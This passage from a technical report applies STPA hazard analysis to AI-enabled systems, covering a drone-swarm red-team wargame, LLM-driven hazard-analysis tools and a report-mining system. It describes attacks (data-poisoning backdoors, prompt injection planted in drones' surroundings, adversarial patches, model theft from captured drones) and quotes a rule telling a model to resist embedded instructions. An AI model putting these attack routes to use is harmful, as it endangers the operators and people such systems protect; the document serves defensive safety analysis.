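Ordinary quality tests therefore show this kind of damage, and developers can estimate how much of it they can tolerate. The estimate is complicated because the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time, whereas the usual smooth models predict a = 2. It also does not apply to deliberate attacks. Corrupting 0.00016% of the text would look harmless under any such formula, but that share was enough to implant a backdoor in the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained.

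An attacker can also respond to a defence by writing new documents when a filter catches the old ones, whereas the tired doctor's errors are gone once the clinic corrects the batch. After a suspected attack, the developers should also examine other models trained on the same sources.

These objections apply to causes and tests, not to the dangerous state, so they don't require two hazards. The clinic can keep one hazard for the untreated patient and list the accidents and the attack as separate scenarios, each with its own evidence. A good score on clean images would be some evidence against random labelling errors but hardly any against a backdoor. The ruler needs a different test, with images from a clinic that photographs lesions differently.

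## A drone-swarm wargame: mission failure and sensitive information

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University. A defending team and an attacking team separately analysed the same fictional system, a swarm of drones that watches the edge of a military base. Both teams wrote loss lists, whereas every earlier list in this report came from people who wanted to protect a system.

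### One operator, one agent and many drones

One operator supervises the whole swarm, so most tasks are automated. The operator tells a language-model agent what they want. The agent sends mission commands through a tool server (software that lets a language model operate other programs) to a flight control system, which turns them into movements. A vision model looks for people and objects in the sensor data, and its detections can trigger alerts to the operator. In STPA's terms, the operator, the agent and the flight control system are controllers at different levels, and the vision model provides part of their feedback.

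The defending team, Blue, used STPA-Sec in the usual way. The attacking team, Red, used a modified version and began by choosing the losses and hazards it wanted to cause. Red knew too little about how Blue had built the system to draw the control diagram directly, so it used Poh's design process to work out what any system of this kind would have to do. This gave five responsibilities: decide on a mission plan, avoid obstacles and other aircraft, turn the plan into actions, keep the drone stable on its route, and recognise and remember anything worth reporting. All five were present in Blue's system. Red then looked for unsafe control actions, preferred attacks that would work against many possible designs, and noted what reconnaissance it would need first.

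Walsh and colleagues wanted to correct two faults that Sinha, also at SEI, had found in attack exercises on generative AI. Testers tend to attack the model instead of the system around it, and they rarely connect their findings to real-world harm. A team that has to start from losses should be less likely to make either mistake.

### The same losses in a different order

Both teams arrived at the same four losses but numbered them differently.

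| Loss | Blue (defenders) | Red (attackers) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of life or injury | L-1 | L-3 |
| Loss of equipment or property | L-2 | L-4 |
| Loss of mission (base defence) | L-3 | L-2 |
| Loss of sensitive information | L-4 | L-1 |

The agreement is weaker evidence that the list is complete than it seems, because the sample list in the *STPA Handbook* contains very similar losses and anyone trained in the method has probably seen it. The sample puts life first, then the vehicle, the mission and sensitive information. Blue uses the same order, so it may have followed the sample without meaning to rank the losses. Red's order differs and is more likely to be deliberate. It would suit an attacker who cares more about the base's secrets than about killing anyone.

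In STPA, a loss's number is only a label that later entries use to refer to it. Leveson and Thomas allow stakeholders to rank the losses but do not require it. Any ranking carries over to everything that refers to those losses. A drone that flies too close to a helicopter could kill the crew, and if the enemy captures a drone, equipment and perhaps information are lost. If the analysts rank each hazard by the worst loss it can cause, the near-collision ranks above the captured drone in Blue's order and below it in Red's.

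Even a deliberate ranking of four labels does not show how much worse one loss is than another. If the defenders applied Blue's order strictly, they would have to treat one sprained ankle as worse than the fall of the base, which no commander would accept. To settle real conflicts, stakeholders also have to say how much of one loss they would tolerate to avoid another.

Some analysts add numbers to STPA for this reason. A 2023 guide from VTT, a Finnish research organisation, offers a Risk Priority Number for picking out the most critical results. Such a number is usually the product of scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) proposes a way to rank unsafe control actions and tries it on electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. Likelihood scores are doubtful when the cause is an attacker, who may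 choose a route because the defenders have scored it as unlikely.

The two orders also measure different things. Blue's order, if Blue meant it as a ranking, reflects how bad each loss would be, while Red's reflects what an enemy might want. A defender who ranks information last and assigns defenses accordingly could leave open the route the enemy would most like to take. But Red's order is a guess about the enemy's motives by people playing the enemy, and STPA-Sec starts from losses because such guesses are usually poor. It seems reasonable for Blue to use Red's order as a reason to recheck the bottom of its own list, but not as a forecast of what an enemy will do.

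### How a commander's answers become a loss list

Both teams listed the failure of base defence, but the slides do not define what counts as failure. At a real base, the analysts could ask the commanders. In *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017) developed a structured discussion for this purpose, called the War Room. It builds on Young and Leveson's argument that security work should protect the mission. However, Carter and colleagues think that analysts should not apply STPA-Sec on their own, because their results may not match what the system's users know and expect.

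The analysts bring together designers, commanders, operators and maintenance technicians. They first check that they understand what the system does and what the mission is for. They then ask for the mission's goals, criteria for success, possible reasons for failure, and outcomes the planners would find unacceptable. Finally, they challenge people's routines with "what if" questions, such as what an operator would do if part of the system stopped working. Horowitz, Beling and colleagues (2017), in *Security Engineering*, a longer report on the same project, add that the discussion should identify which consequences of a cyberattack worry the stakeholders most.

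Carter and colleagues tried the method on a small reconnaissance drone with two commanders, two designers and one analyst. The commanders said the mission would fail if the drone could not send video, and they would then have to get the information another way, perhaps by sending soldiers. The designers said losing the GPS signal would not necessarily end the mission, because the drone could continue with inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own movements. These answers led Carter and colleagues to give the integrity of the video top priority among the things to protect. Unlike the numbers in the wargame, this priority comes with a reason that a reviewer can check.

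The resulting losses, in order of priority, were:

1. Loss of resources, including people, because information was wrong or missing
2. Loss of classified or sensitive technology, knowledge or systems
3. Loss of valuable equipment, personnel or civilians because the drone went out of control

Losing the drone matters less, since it is small and the missing intelligence could do far more harm. But two of these entries include a cause, which the *Handbook* advises against, and this affects the ranking. A soldier's death in an ambush that the video missed comes under the top entry, while a civilian's death from the falling drone comes under the bottom one. The commanders may have thought that bad intelligence would kill more people, but the list does not show this. With a single entry for loss of life, they would have had to compare the two dangers directly.

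The commanders' criteria for success and failure also overlap. The mission succeeds if the drone sends clear, continuous video, whatever the video shows, and fails if the drone does not detect a real threat. If the drone sends clear, continuous video of a disguised enemy soldier but does not detect him as a threat, the mission both succeeds and fails. An analyst who noticed this could ask the commanders which criterion they would give up.

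The War Room does help with a difficulty that came up at the nuclear plant, where the hazard of not supplying power was almost the same as the loss. Analysts have to write the mission as a task that contributes to a higher purpose, so they can put the hazard at the level of the task and the loss at the level of the purpose. In the wargame, the hazard is that the system does not detect hostile activity, and the loss is that the defence of the base fails. A guard at the gate may still stop an intruder whom the drones missed. The drones' designers can influence detection, but they do not control the guard.

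The approach leaves out the interests of people outside the mission. Carter and colleagues consider security measures a waste of resources if they go beyond assuring safe behaviour in the mission. People living near the base might object to drones filming their gardens, but no participant would represent them. The reconnaissance list mentions civilians only as possible casualties. The example also included no maintenance technicians, although the method calls for them, and Carter and colleagues did not compare the method's results with those of analysts working alone.

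### The hazard that the defenders missed

The hazard lists in the wargame are less alike than the loss lists.

| Blue's hazards | Red's hazards |
|---|---|
| Drone does not keep minimum separation from other objects in flight | Drone too close to other aircraft |
| Drone does not keep minimum separation from terrain | Drone too close to the ground or objects |
| System falsely detects hostile activity; system does not detect hostile activity | Drone cannot accurately collect and report mission data |
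| System transmits information on an unsecured channel; system releases information to an unauthorised party | Drone cannot protect mission data from compromise |
| An adversary captures the drone | A malicious actor gets physical access to the drone |
| (missing) | Drone becomes uncontrollable |

Walsh and colleagues say the overlap makes sense because hazards do not depend on how a system is built. Red knew little about the design and still found nearly everything on Blue's list, which is a point in STPA-Sec's favour.

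Blue's two detection hazards are more useful than Red's combined one because false and missed detections can have very different consequences. In Horowitz and colleagues' design for a hypothetical field of about 50 remote-controlled land mines, the designers worry that the operator might detonate a mine when a harmless person wanders in, or fail to detonate one when an enemy approaches. In the wargame, a false detection mostly takes up the operator's attention, but an enemy can exploit that. One of Red's attacks overwhelms the operator with alerts from several drones at once.

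Blue also omitted the uncontrollable drone, but it is less clear how much this weakened its analysis, because an analyst could call loss of control a cause of Blue's other hazards. If such a drone hits something, lands in enemy territory or leaves its post, one of those hazards applies. Still, loss of control passes the test for a hazard, because designers can reduce the chance of it and it could lead to a loss before the drone comes near anything. It also adds a constraint that the other hazards do not state, that somebody must always be able to steer the drone or bring it down. Several of Red's attacks threaten that ability, including radio jamming, triggering the drone's fail-safes, and leaving it unable to navigate.

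Blue could have found this hazard in the earlier work by Carter and colleagues, who listed loss of control in an unacceptable area as one of three hazards for their reconnaissance drone. Comparing a new hazard list with published ones for similar systems takes little effort, and here it would have let Blue catch the omission before Red did.

Neither list has a hazard for gaps in the drones' coverage. Most entries describe a single drone, and Blue's four entries about the whole system concern wrong or missed detections and unprotected information. But the perimeter is safe only if the drones together cover all of it. "A stretch of the perimeter has no drone watching it" would be a useful addition, because this can happen even when every drone is flying safely and reporting accurately.

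### Twenty-one attacks, mostly on paper

Walsh and colleagues work through three attacks involving one unsafe control action, in which a drone issues no alert even though an unidentified person is present. Each attack has a different result.

Red reasoned that drones at a base must not raise an alert for the base's own soldiers, so it planned to disguise its soldiers as Blue's. Blue had anticipated this and would identify its own people with AprilTags, which are printed markers that a camera can read. Walsh and colleagues judge that the attack fails. They do not discuss whether Red could photograph a tag and print a copy, and a soldier wearing a copied tag might well get past the drones.

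Red next proposed an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make a vision model miss the person wearing it. As defences, Blue had considered training the model on such patterns and processing the images to weaken their effect. The verdict was that only practical testing could settle the matter.

The drones automatically leave their planned route to investigate anything ambiguous, so in the successful attack Red would create something ambiguous in one place and enter at another. Blue had no defence against this. The attack does not fool any model, and every component would do what its designers intended, as in the Mars Polar Lander accident. A better vision model would not necessarily help, but a rule that another drone must cover the gap left by a diverted one probably would.

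The totals for all of Red's attacks are as follows.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the attack relevant? | 20 yes, 1 no |
| Had Blue anticipated it? | 10 yes, 11 no |
| Did it succeed? | 3 yes, 7 partly, 11 no |

The 20 relevant attacks are good evidence that a team can plan sensibly without detailed knowledge of the target. Red also attacked the system broadly, as Walsh and colleagues had hoped. Judging by their names, only about five of the 20 attacks named in the slides aim mainly at a learned component. These include prompt injection, which here means planting instructions in the drones' physical surroundings that the language model may follow. The other attacks include using mirrors to confuse the distance sensors, draining the batteries, stringing up wires too thin to see, and waiting for bad weather.

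The results are weaker evidence about the defence. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables a defending team to anticipate attacks. Blue anticipated ten but missed slightly more than half of the attacks. The exercise also had no comparison team using a different method or none, so Blue might have done equally well with a list of known attacks.

The totals also leave out the figure that would matter most for STPA-Sec, which is how many of the 11 unanticipated attacks failed anyway. Supporters of STPA-Sec claim that preventing a dangerous state defeats attacks that nobody foresaw, and checking this claim requires that figure. At least one unanticipated attack must have failed, since 11 attacks failed and Blue had anticipated only ten, but that one could be the irrelevant attack. From the totals alone, Blue's defences could have stopped almost all the attacks it had not foreseen,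 or none of the relevant ones.

The percentages have other limits. This was one exercise on one fictional system, and Red chose which attacks to include, so the 48% success rate (counting partial successes) is not the chance that a real attack would work. Some results, such as the patch attack's, are opinions about what would happen, because each of the 21 attacks had to go into one of the three groups whether or not anyone had tested it. Walsh and colleagues do not report each team's size or experience, or who judged the outcomes.

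The analysts' experience probably matters a good deal. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) draws lessons from auditing a government STPA project. For high-consequence projects, it would require certified practitioners, an analysis plan, and formal approval by a lead STPA engineer. Young is a consultant, so he has some stake in such rules, but an exercise is hard to compare with others if it doesn't describe its analysts.

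The slides seem to be the only public account of the wargame. SEI (2026) released a webcast in April that introduces STPA for AI systems, but its description does not mention the exercise. A fuller report with the outcome and the reasoning for each attack would answer several of these objections.

### Reputation and the contents of a captured drone

One of Red's attacks would damage the base's reputation by making a drone's GPS position drift, perhaps sending it over a neighbouring town. Neither team listed reputation as a loss, although the *Handbook* names it in its definition of the term. The *Handbook*'s numbered sample also omits it, which again suggests that the teams may have worked from that sample. Red evidently thought of this goal only when inventing attacks.

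Leveson and Thomas would have the analysts either revise the list at this point or record that they excluded reputation on purpose. The right choice depends on why bad publicity matters to the commander. If it matters only because it could force the base to ground its drones, it is a step towards loss of mission. If the commander would mind it anyway, it needs its own number in the list and a hazard, such as "a drone flies outside the area that the base has permission to watch".

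The absence of attacks on information is more surprising, because Red had ranked the loss of sensitive information first. None of the 20 names describes an attempt to obtain information. Some of the attacks could still expose it, since an adversary may recover a drone that crashes into a wire or leaves its permitted area, and a prompt injection might cause the agent to disclose sensitive information. But the order of the losses seems to have had little influence on which attacks Red designed. This is some evidence against Walsh and colleagues' finding that system theory directs attackers towards high-value losses.

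None of the named attacks would copy a model or reveal its training data either, although both teams listed the enemy getting hold of a drone. If the vision model runs on the drone, the enemy may then have the model's file and would not need the thousands of queries that model extraction can take. They could test adversarial patches on their own copy until one worked, without flying near the base. They might also try membership inference or model inversion to learn what the training images showed, which could include the base's own soldiers and vehicles.

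"Loss of sensitive information" is broad enough to cover all this, but the hazards that refer to it concern mission data and channels. An engineer working from those hazards would encrypt the video but might leave the model file readable. The entries below, written for this reference, name the model explicitly and assume it runs on the drone.

| Label | Entry | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 | The defence of the base fails | |
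| L-2 | Outsiders obtain a working copy of the vision model | |
| H-1 | A drone outside the base's control carries a readable copy of the model | L-1, L-2 |
| H-2 | A stretch of the perimeter has no working drone watching it | L-1 |
| UCA-1 | The drone does not erase the model when it has come down outside the base | H-1 |
| UCA-2 | The drone erases the model when it has only lost its radio signal briefly | H-2 |

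H-1 leads to both losses because a stolen model helps Red defeat the drones that are still flying. Preventing UCA-1 makes UCA-2 more likely, and vice versa. Red can jam radio signals, so if the drones erase their models as soon as the signal drops, Red can blind the whole swarm without touching it. But if the drones wait too long, Red can pick one up and remove its memory.

This decision depends on the order of the losses. A commander who ranks the mission above information, as in Blue's numbering, would want the drones to wait, while one who shared Red's priorities would want them to erase early. Neither ranking is enough to set the number of minutes to allow. The engineers would have to ask the commander a War Room question, such as what the guards would do if half the drones went blind during an attack.

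## Language-processing tools: losses without a physical process

Software that produces only text can harm people only when somebody reads the text and either acts on it or was not entitled to see it. Analysts have applied STPA to at least two such systems. One uses a language model to draft hazard analyses, and the other searches managers' weekly reports for risks that several customers share.

### A hazard-analysis tool that analyses itself

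*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that carries out STPA with a language model. The user supplies a short description of a product, such as an infusion pump, and the model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. Ordinary code then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that combination does not apply.

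The researchers then gave the tool a description of itself. The tool's controllers are the language model, the code that checks the model's output, a component that compares several models' answers, a gate that blocks the export of faulty reports, and the engineer in charge. Their control actions include generating hazards, overriding the gate and distributing the report. Claude Opus 4.8 listed 13 losses, 15 hazards and 156 unsafe control actions.

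The presentation *Is my STPA tool safe?* (2025) proposed using STPA to set requirements for STPA software, and *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025) used STPA to find risks in how such models behave and how engineers work with them. Tetteh and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the gap when they say that earlier work had analysed every system except the language-model tool itself.

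### Loss numbers without the losses

The paper does not list the 13 losses, which are included with the code. It lists nine of the 15 hazards and identifies by number the losses each one leads to. The table gives shortened versions of the four listed hazards that concern leaked information or the integrity of the analysis.

| Hazard | State | Leads to | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-7 | Confidential content is in an outbound channel, such as a request to the model's provider, a log or an emailed report | L-7 | High |
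| H-8 | The tool processes input data as instructions, which then steer the analysis | L-8, L-1, L-3, L-4 | High |
| H-9 | The analysis, its manifest or its audit log is corrupted, inconsistent or lost | L-5, L-6, L-9 | High |
| H-13 | Details from an earlier session appear in the analysis of another product | L-7, L-1, L-10 | Medium |

The hazards linked to each loss give some basis for guessing what the loss is. L-7 is the only loss for H-7, so it must be some kind of disclosure. That reading also fits H-13, where one manufacturer's details could appear in another's report. L-4 appears in six of the nine printed hazards, including an invented safety standard and an exported report that failed its checks, so it may be that engineers trust a flawed analysis. L-2 and L-12 appear in none of the nine.

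H-8 seems to be missing a link to L-7. According to the tool's instructions, a tampered product description might contain an attempt to extract content from other sessions, and such extraction would disclose confidential material. H-14 is the hazard that reviewers cannot detect gaps because entries lack valid links to their parents, and readers who have only the paper have much the same difficulty.

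The loss list below is therefore this reference's own. It labels losses with letters to avoid confusion with the paper's numbers, and its last column refers to the four hazards above.

| Label | Loss | Who objects | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | People are injured because engineers relied on an analysis that left out or understated a danger | Users of the product | H-8, H-9, H-13 |
| B | Confidential information about a product reaches people who are not entitled to it | The product's manufacturer | H-7, H-8, H-13 |
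| C | Engineers have to repeat safety work that they cannot recover | The product's manufacturer | H-9 |

The list excludes theft of the language model, because the model belongs to an outside provider and the tool's owners never hold its file.

### Hazards that were already in the prompt

Some of the printed hazards closely resemble the model's instructions, which the researchers call a constitution. The constitution contains 21 principles about writing an analysis and eight about governing the tool. One of the eight is to resist embedded instructions that would change the scope, suppress or downgrade hazards, or reveal the constitution. Hazard H-8 lists nearly the same aims. Another of the eight is to include an unsafe control action about sensitive content that stays in the logs too long.

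Tetteh and colleagues report that two Claude models, working under the full constitution, recovered all eight governing principles from the tool's own description. Part of this result is presumably repetition, so the runs without any constitution are better evidence. In those runs, two older GPT models still covered an average of 4.7 of the eight. The same key-phrase search found almost none of the eight in analyses of an automatic brake, so a model can evidently find many of these problems unprompted when the system is an AI tool.

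The search covered hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints, but not losses, so none of these scores shows whether the tool started with the right losses.

### Confidence grades and who checked the results

The constitution requires the model to grade its confidence in every hazard, unsafe control action and constraint as high, medium or low, to give its reasoning or evidence, and to flag anything it inferred. A grade is therefore the model's assessment of its own entry, not a measure of how likely the hazard is or how bad the loss would be. The instructions don't define the boundary between medium and high. Of the nine printed hazards, five are graded high and four medium.

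Eight pieces of code then check the finished analysis for vague wording, missing links, missing grades, unlisted safety standards and similar errors of form. They can confirm that H-7 refers to a loss, but not that it is the right loss. If they find errors, the gate blocks the PDF and the email until an engineer corrects them or records a reason for overriding the gate.

The tool also compares analyses by different models. As a further check, the researchers had GPT-4o score a set of the tool's self-analyses and compared its scores with those of the phrase search. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39. GPT-4o had written some of the analyses it scored.

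No practising safety engineer independently scored any of the results. Tetteh and colleagues call such scoring the most important validation still outstanding and describe the tool as an aid to expert review. The model also seems to have filled too many slots. It marked none of the 156 as inapplicable, although a quarter of them concern an action stopping too soon or lasting too long, and some actions, such as overriding a gate, are instantaneous.

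### Weekly reports and risks shared by customers

*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) analyses a system at The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises on space programmes. Managers who work with customers write weekly reports. A language model picks out paragraphs with a negative tone, and another model compares them across customers. If two customers' problems are at least 65% similar, the system passes them to a person as a possible "enterprise risk", a risk that affects several customers, such as a shortage of consumables at a launch base.

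The presentation lists four losses. The numbers are added here.

- L-1: Customers' needs go unmet.
- L-2: Customer data is compromised.
- L-3: The company fails to identify valid enterprise risks.
- L-4: The system's costs take resources away from other priority technologies.

It then lists eight hazards, each with a constraint, but does not show which losses they lead to, so the third column below is this report's interpretation.

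| Hazard | Constraint | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Managers do not record negative items | Guidance on reports stresses negative items | L-1, L-3 |
| Open-source models contain backdoor malware | Security scan of the model, monitoring of the system | L-2, L-3 |
| Flawed model logic misses a whole category of risks | Periodic review of the logic | L-1, L-3 |
| Too many false positives | Limit on the false-positive rate | L-4 |
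| The system overlooks an important enterprise risk | Requirement on the true-positive rate | L-1, L-3 |
| Too many false negatives | Requirement on the true-negative rate | L-1, L-3 |
| Excessive lifetime costs | Simple, cheap models | L-4 |
| The system discloses information covered by non-disclosure agreements | Protection of the model against unauthorised disclosure of data, external or internal | L-2 |

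One loss (L-2) and two hazards, the malware and the disclosure, explicitly concern security. An STPA-Sec analyst could also look for deliberate causes of the other losses and hazards, such as a manager who hides a problem.

The constraint on false negatives appears to be a mistake, because it uses the true-negative rate. That rate is the share of harmless items that the system correctly leaves alone, so a requirement on it limits false positives. To limit missed risks, the designers need a constraint on the true-positive rate, which is already in the row above.

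The analysis separates hazard from loss, although the hazard "The system overlooks an important risk" is very close to L-3. The company also learns of enterprise risks from other sources, including readiness reviews and its work on strategic materials, so a risk that the software misses may still reach the executives.

The disclosure hazard is hard to control. Crombie and Byrne would enforce its constraint with access controls and firewalls, which keep outsiders away from the reports. But the system is meant to notice when one customer's trouble resembles another's. If the company warns one customer because of something in another's confidential report, the warning may reveal that information even if every component works as intended. The people who review the matches would need a rule about what they may pass on, and the constraints include no such rule.

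### Two attacks in the hazard lists

The backdoor malware belongs in a scenario under the test for losses, hazards and scenarios. The company uses the models internally and would object to malware because it could falsify the results or send reports to outsiders. Falsified results and exposed reports are the states to prevent, and malware is one way of reaching them. Unsuitable training reports could also falsify the results, and a careless administrator could expose the reports.

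H-8 in the other analysis has the same problem. Hidden instructions matter because they may cause the analysis to leave out a danger, but a model can also leave one out by mistake. "The released analysis omits or understates a danger" would be a better hazard, with the hidden instructions as one scenario. H-8 also makes a poor constraint, because a language model receives its instructions and the product description as one stream of text, and nobody has a reliable way to make it ignore every instruction in the description.

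Both entries are probably on the lists because someone already knew about the attack. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) takes its hazards from an existing threat model, which reverses the order of STPA-Sec.

### What plays the part of the controlled process

In the d-Nav analysis, the controlled process was the patient's blood glucose. When software produces only text, the obvious candidate for the controlled process is the document. The hazard-analysis tool fits this description, because the model, the checks and the export gate all act on the analysis, and the engineer gets feedback by reading it.

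But a faulty document harms nobody until someone relies on it. For example, the tool might analyse an infusion pump and leave out the danger that the pump keeps running after its tube has come loose. An engineer who trusts the analysis approves a pump without an alarm for this, and a patient misses a vital dose. This example has two control loops: the tool and its user control a document, and the engineer controls the design of the pump, relying partly on that document for information about the design. An omission gives the engineer a wrong process model, as a missed detection did for the drone operator. The engineer may hear of the mistake only after patients have used the pump for years, whereas a drone operator may discover it within minutes.

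Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, describe the same chain for language models that answer questions from a collection of documents. A user enters a query, the system generates an output, the user acts or makes a decision, and then harm may occur. In their fictional business-intelligence case, an undetected poor output is the only one of six scenarios that they rate high in both technical risk and effect on the mission. This supports treating the user as a controller and analysing their ability to notice errors, although the ratings are illustrative, not measured.

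Whether the reader belongs inside the system depends on who is doing the analysis. Guidance from the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, describes a system as a model in the viewer's mind, so the people involved have to agree on a model. The company that makes the tool does not control the engineer, so the last state it can prevent is the release of a faulty analysis. The pump's manufacturer employs the engineer and can use a different hazard, such as "the company approves a design when no qualified person has checked its hazard analysis". Tetteh and colleagues include in their system an engineer who can override the gate, but nobody who designs the product.

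Crombie and Byrne treat people's behaviour as a controlled process, which is a normal use of the method, since Leveson and Thomas also extend STPA to organisations. They show two of their 13 control structures. In one, the chief engineer's office controls "management awareness and compliance" through training, and its feedback is the number and source of negative items in the reports. In the other, the model's developer controls the tuning of the model. Neither structure covers how executives respond once the system has flagged a risk, and L-1 depends on that response.

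Once an unauthorised person has read a confidential report, the loss has occurred, whatever they then decide to do. Charnetzki and Pomales list leaks of sensitive information among the bad outputs, but in their chain of events, harm occurs only after a user acts. For leaks, the process to control is the movement of information, including who receives copies. The same applies if a model reproduces passages from its training data.

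### Loss lists written by language models

Tetteh and colleagues also print the losses that Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B proposed for an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The 12 lists have 7 to 13 entries each. Death, injury and breaches of regulations appear in every list. The researchers also include environmental loss and loss of trust among the core themes that they say every model found, but DeepSeek's list for the pump has no environmental loss and Llama's list for the brake does not mention trust.

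Only four of the 12 lists clearly include the disclosure of information. Llama wrote three of them, and Claude wrote the other, for the drone. For the pump, which is the closest of the three systems to d-Nav, three of the four models omitted the disclosure of patient data but mentioned lost or corrupted records, which would disrupt treatment. Researchers made the same omission in the d-Nav analysis, where a language model helped only with the accounts of attacks. The tool's instructions concern safety, so a prompt about security might well produce better lists, as might newer models.

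The lists also name causes, which the *Handbook*'s rules forbid. For example, "Unintended braking causing rear-end collisions" is an unsafe control action followed by a loss. DeepSeek's list for the drone includes injury to the aircraft's occupants, although a drone normally has none. A person would probably spot that error quickly, but noticing a missing loss is much harder.

Agreement between models is a weak safeguard against such gaps, and it is also difficult to measure. The tool compares two entries by their words, after removing common ones such as "the". If A and B are the two sets of words, the similarity is

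J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

and the tool accepts a match when J is at least 0.4. "Patient dies of an overdose" and "excess medication kills the patient" share one word out of six, so J is 0.17 and the tool counts them as different losses. When two GPT models analysed the tool itself, this method matched 25.7% of their losses. A method that compares meanings matched 86.8%, which Tetteh and colleagues treat as an upper limit. Even perfect agreement could mean only that both models had forgotten the same loss.

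Hazards seem harder for language models to write than losses. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a workshop presentation, ChatGPT listed failures of a satellite's components as hazards. When asked to follow STPA's rules, it listed more component failures, which the presenter called "still very wrong" because a hazard should be a state of the whole satellite. Antunes da Silva (2025) trained classifiers to check sentences taken from STPA presentations. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time for losses, 96% for constraints and 79% for hazards. Such a tool could catch a badly worded hazard, but it checks one sentence at a time and cannot find a loss that nobody has written down.
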